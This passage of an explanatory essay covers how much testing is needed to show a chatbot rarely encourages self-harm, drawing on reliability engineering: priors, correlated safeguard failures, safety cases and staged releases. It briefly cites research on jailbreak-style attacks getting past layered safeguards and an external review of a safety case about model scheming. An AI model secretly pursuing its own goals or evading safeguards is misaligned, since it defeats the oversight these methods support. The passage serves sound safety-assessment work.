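Chatbots produce evidence much faster than aircraft or cars, but that evidence also goes out of date faster. If a company replaces its model every 13 weeks, a chatbot that receives 10 million relevant messages a week answers 130 million in that time, far more than the 300,000 needed. A chatbot that receives 10,000 a week would answer only 130,000. Even if its company graded every reply and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 43,000, so the company could not support the claim from real use before it replaced the model.

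Driving records have a similar weakness. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. But the calculation is still a useful check. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that systems normally change, but recommends asking whether the evidence would support a claim even if they didn't. If 130,000 clean replies can't support a claim about one fixed model, they can't support the same claim about a series of different models.

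A chatbot's input is also far more varied than that of the flight software Butler and Finelli had in mind. A flight-control program reads a fixed set of sensors, while a chatbot has to respond to anything a person can write, in the context of the whole conversation so far. Butler and Finelli assume in their calculation that each input has the same chance of causing a failure, and they warn that reliability is even harder to measure if that chance changes over time. A chatbot's chance of failing may rise during a long conversation, so a company would need to test the hundredth reply separately from the first.

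A chatbot's failures are also harder to notice than a car's. Waymo's cars record collisions with their sensors, and the company must report even minor ones to the federal government. Records for human drivers are much less complete. The federal government estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of crashes with injuries, so Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for these crashes to include unreported ones. A company can't make a similar adjustment for its chatbot unless it knows what share of the failures it misses.

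Waymo can also compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often friends or strangers online encourage someone to harm themselves, so the most practical comparison for a chatbot is with its previous version. Suppose a company's old model failed once in 100,000 replies. To see a difference as clear as Waymo's 3 crashes against 58, the company would need to grade about 5.8 million replies from each model.

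## What do reliability engineers add to testing?

Testing alone would take too long to prove that a system meets the strictest reliability targets, so engineers combine it with other evidence. They use what they knew before the test, add safeguards that catch failures, write down the whole argument so that others can challenge it, and control what happens when the system changes.

### A prior that assumes very little

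A prior can reduce the number of clean replies a tester needs, but nobody can justify a detailed belief about every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask an expert for only one belief, such as being 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below some value. They then use the prior that fits this belief and is least favorable to the system, a method engineers call conservative Bayesian inference.

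Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to systems that occasionally fail, such as self-driving cars. Suppose engineers have confidence *c* that the failure rate is no higher than a goal *g*, and want to show that it is below a looser limit *b*. After *n* clean replies, their confidence in the limit is at least

*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

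For example, a company might be 90 percent confident that it met its target failure rate of 1 in a million. The worst prior puts that 90 percent on a rate of 1 in a million and the other 10 percent just above the limit of 1 in 100,000. It is the worst because a rate below 1 in a million would make a clean test more likely, which would help the company, and a test could easily rule out rates far above the limit. After 83,000 clean replies, the two parts of the formula are about 0.83 and 0.044, so the odds are 19 to 1 that the chatbot meets the limit, or 95 percent confidence.

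| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean replies needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |
| No prior (rule of three) | 300,000 |

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 90 percent prior reduces the number of miles required without a death from 275 million to 69 million, while a 10 percent prior raises it to 476 million.

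The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from the prior. A company that is 90 percent confident of a rate below 1 in a million is already at least 90 percent confident of one below 1 in 100,000, so the 83,000 replies only raise that confidence from 90 to 95 percent. The method also can't support a stronger claim than the prior does, so the company can't conclude that the rate is below 1 in a million, however many clean replies it collects.

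A failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the company assumes that no chatbot can fail less often than once in a billion replies. After one failure, it would need about 996,000 replies, compared with 475,000 under the ordinary method. The worst prior now puts the 90 percent on a rate of 1 in a billion. A failure would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so seeing one is strong evidence for the bad rate.

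It is hard to see what could justify a 90 percent prior for a language model. Engineers sometimes base one on a simple safety component whose design they have verified, but nobody can verify a language model that way. The prior could also rest on the record of earlier versions. If eight earlier versions all met the goal, a uniform prior would give 90 percent confidence in a ninth built the same way. But showing that one version fails less than once in a million replies takes about 3 million replies without a failure, so eight versions would take 24 million. Testing the new model directly would take only 3 million.

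For a chatbot, the method is therefore more useful for showing how much a company relies on its optimism than for reducing the number of tests. Bishop and colleagues also assume that the test cases match real use and that the judge never makes a mistake.

### Safeguards that fail together

A company can add a filter that reads each reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. The failure rate for users is then

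rate at which the model fails × share of those failures that the filter misses.

If the model fails 1 time in 1,000 and the filter misses 1 bad reply in 100, bad replies get through 1 time in 100,000, provided the two make their errors independently. If the filter instead misses 20 percent of the bad replies this model produces, the rate is 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit of 1 in 100,000.

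That can happen simply because the same messages are hard for both the model and the filter. Suppose 1 percent of relevant messages are hard, and the model fails on 1 in 10 of these but never on the rest, for an overall rate of 1 in 1,000. The filter misses 20 percent of bad replies to hard messages and 0.8 percent of bad replies to the others. If the company tests the filter on bad replies to the usual mix of messages, it will measure a miss rate of about 1 percent. But the model's failures all come from hard messages, so the filter will miss 20 percent of them.

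In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption about ordinary software. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then using whichever output most of the programs agreed on. This works best if the programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

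The overlap between some programs was far greater. One from the University of Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936. By chance they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325. The Virginia program failed on 0.2 percent of all inputs, but on 35 percent of those where the other program failed. The students had been told not to discuss the project, yet some made the same mistakes. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers.

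Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs and did not show that multiple versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a later study by Hatton found useful gains even without independence. The filter in the example is also useful because it reduces the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

Language models share errors too. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a majority vote among five programs brought less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make one advanced model less useful for checking another.

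The most relevant measurement comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studied defenses against attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The defenses tended to fail on the same cases, and 71 percent of that association came from how easily each harmful behavior could be drawn out of the undefended model. This is consistent with some messages being hard for every safeguard. The researchers could not rule out that their test design and grading contributed to the overlap, and they tested deliberate attacks rather than conversations with people in crisis.

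Safeguards that fail for the same reasons protect users little better than a single safeguard (*Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, 2026). So a company should choose safeguards that work differently from each other, for instance by having the filter read the whole conversation rather than only the last reply. In the Ash app, the chatbot understood a user's private code for self-harm that the separate classifier had missed.

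The company can measure the overlap by running the filter on the model's own failures. In the example, 3,000 hard messages would lead to about 300 failures, and the filter would miss about 60 of them. The company would also need to record misses separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that don't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

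A test on hard messages can reveal that two safeguards fail together, but it can't show that they work on all messages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that nobody can estimate the effectiveness of a car's safety monitor separately from the car it protects. The same applies to a chatbot's filter. The filter makes the chatbot safer, but without further assumptions, a company still needs 300,000 clean replies from the model and filter together to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

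### Writing the argument down

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its safety depended partly on software that was supposed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could make up for more of the software's failures. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it.

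They could make that decision because the plant had a safety case, a structured argument in which the writers break the main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a safety case for a coding agent. The example also lists "defeaters", meaning doubts that could undo a claim.

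A company could do the same for its chatbot. The main claim might be that, over the next three months, when adults send the consumer app relevant messages in English, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its replies will encourage self-harm.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test messages are like real ones | Random sample of last month's relevant messages, one per user | The detector may miss indirect hints |
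| The graders recognize failures | They caught all 300 known failures hidden among the test replies | New failures may be subtler |
| The app rarely fails on these messages | About 373,000 replies with no confirmed failures | The users never saw or reacted to the new replies |
| Long conversations are no worse | A separate test of replies late in conversations | The longest conversations are rare |
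| The app will stay as safe for three months | Rules for retesting it after every change | Users may start to use it differently |

These doubts add up. If each of the five smaller claims has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25 percent. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the company would have to reduce the doubt about each claim to about 1 percent.

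A small doubt about the whole argument can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and that the true failure rate would then be 1 in 1,000. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, as much as the entire limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the system might always fail if the expert is wrong. Without any tests, the expert would then have to be 99.91 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 before anyone could safely plan on 1 in 1,000. A company therefore also needs good evidence that the rate would not be very high even if its main argument failed.

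Critics worry that people write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this assumption had undermined its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the inquiry in its discussion of AI safety cases.

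One remedy is to have outsiders look for flaws. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, which means a model secretly pursuing its own goals. Two reviewers examined separate branches of the argument, listed doubts about each claim, and criticized each other's work. They found that the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the evidence, which covered only scheming in one setting inside the company. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it tested its chatbot only with adults writing in English and claimed that it almost never encourages anyone to self-harm.

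Another objection is that numbers can make a guess look precise. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses 2,440 test results to calculate confidence in a system that detects cones. The sample was so large that the formula left only 0.08 percent for uncertainty, so the researchers added more to allow for possible problems with the data. How much to add is a matter of judgment, but an explicit number at least gives reviewers something to dispute. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, nobody had clearly said how confident the regulators needed to be in the Sizewell B case.

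Kaur suggests checking whether a safety case claims more confidence than its evidence can support. Each piece of evidence can change the odds only by a certain factor, so all the evidence together can justify only so much confidence. Kaur has not worked out how to combine these factors when some of the evidence is not statistical.

### What survives a change

A safety case describes one version of a chatbot, and a change can make some of its evidence worthless while leaving the rest intact.

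| Change | Evidence the company can keep | Evidence it needs again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The definition of failure and the sample of users' messages | Failure counts, the filter's miss rate, and the graders' accuracy on the new model's failures |
| New hidden instructions | The same, plus tests of the model without instructions | Failure counts for the app, and checks of the filter and graders on its new replies |
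| New filter | Graded replies from before filtering | The new filter's miss rate |
| New country or feature | Results for existing uses | Results for the new use |

Of these changes, replacing the filter takes the least work to test. If the company has kept the model's graded replies, it can run the new filter on them without generating or grading replies again. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes annotating a safety case so that software can find the evidence that a change has put in doubt.

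Companies may overlook changes smaller than a new model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends retesting after changes to instructions or memory too, and adding past failures to a permanent set of test cases. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and new kinds of cases. It also proposes measuring the share of cases in which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as one answering and the other refusing.

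A new version of a chatbot could fail much more often than the old one even if tests find little difference between them. Suppose graders mark both versions' replies to 3,000 randomly chosen relevant messages as failures or not, and the two versions' marks never differ. By the rule of three, the marks could still differ on up to 1 in 1,000 of all relevant messages. If the old version failed once in 100,000 replies, the new one could fail about 100 times as often.

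Conservative Bayesian inference can also use an old version's results to calculate how many clean replies a new version needs. Suppose the old version gave the 83,000 clean replies from the earlier example. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more. If it is 99 percent confident, it needs about 24,000 more under the formula from Zhao and colleagues, and if it is 80 percent confident, about 219,000. The last figure is larger than 83,000 because the company's 90 percent prior applied only to the old version. Even 80 percent confidence would need a good justification, since new models sometimes respond worse than their predecessors to people who discuss suicide.

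### Releasing a new version in stages

A company can collect the missing evidence before releasing a new model to everyone. It can first run the model on real messages and grade its replies without showing them to users. It can then release the model to a small, random share of users and expand the release only if few failures occur.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how long each stage can safely be if the system may be free of faults. If a company is 90 percent confident that its system has no faults, a clean run gives at least 95 percent confidence that the next run, three times as long, will also be clean. After 1,000 clean replies, the company could continue for another 3,000 and, if those are also clean, for another 12,000.

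This works for only a short time with a chatbot, because no chatbot is free of faults. The next stage would have 48,000 replies, and even a chatbot that fails once in a million replies would have almost a 5 percent chance of failing at least once in that stage. Since a single failure ends all confidence in the system under this method, a chatbot needs a stopping rule that allows for an occasional failure.

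Suppose the company gives the new version to 1 percent of users, who send 100,000 relevant messages in the first week, and withdraws it if graders find three failures. If the version fails once in 10,000 replies, the company has a 99.7 percent chance of withdrawing it, typically after about two days. Releasing that version to everyone would have led to about 1,000 failures in the first week. If the version fails once in 100,000 replies, exactly at the limit, the chance of withdrawing it is 8 percent.

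Passing this stage doesn't show that a version meets the limit, because with two failures in 100,000 replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 16,000. The company could then expand to 10 percent of users and continue until it has graded 776,000 replies in total, which would take about five more days. If it has found no more than three failures by then, it can support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The first stage doesn't make it easier for a bad version to pass, because it can stop the release but can't approve it. If the company changes the chatbot during the test, it has to start counting again.

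All of this depends on how quickly graders find the failures. If a version fails once in 10,000 replies, each day of delay allows about 1.4 more failures when 1 percent of users have it, and about 140 when everyone does.
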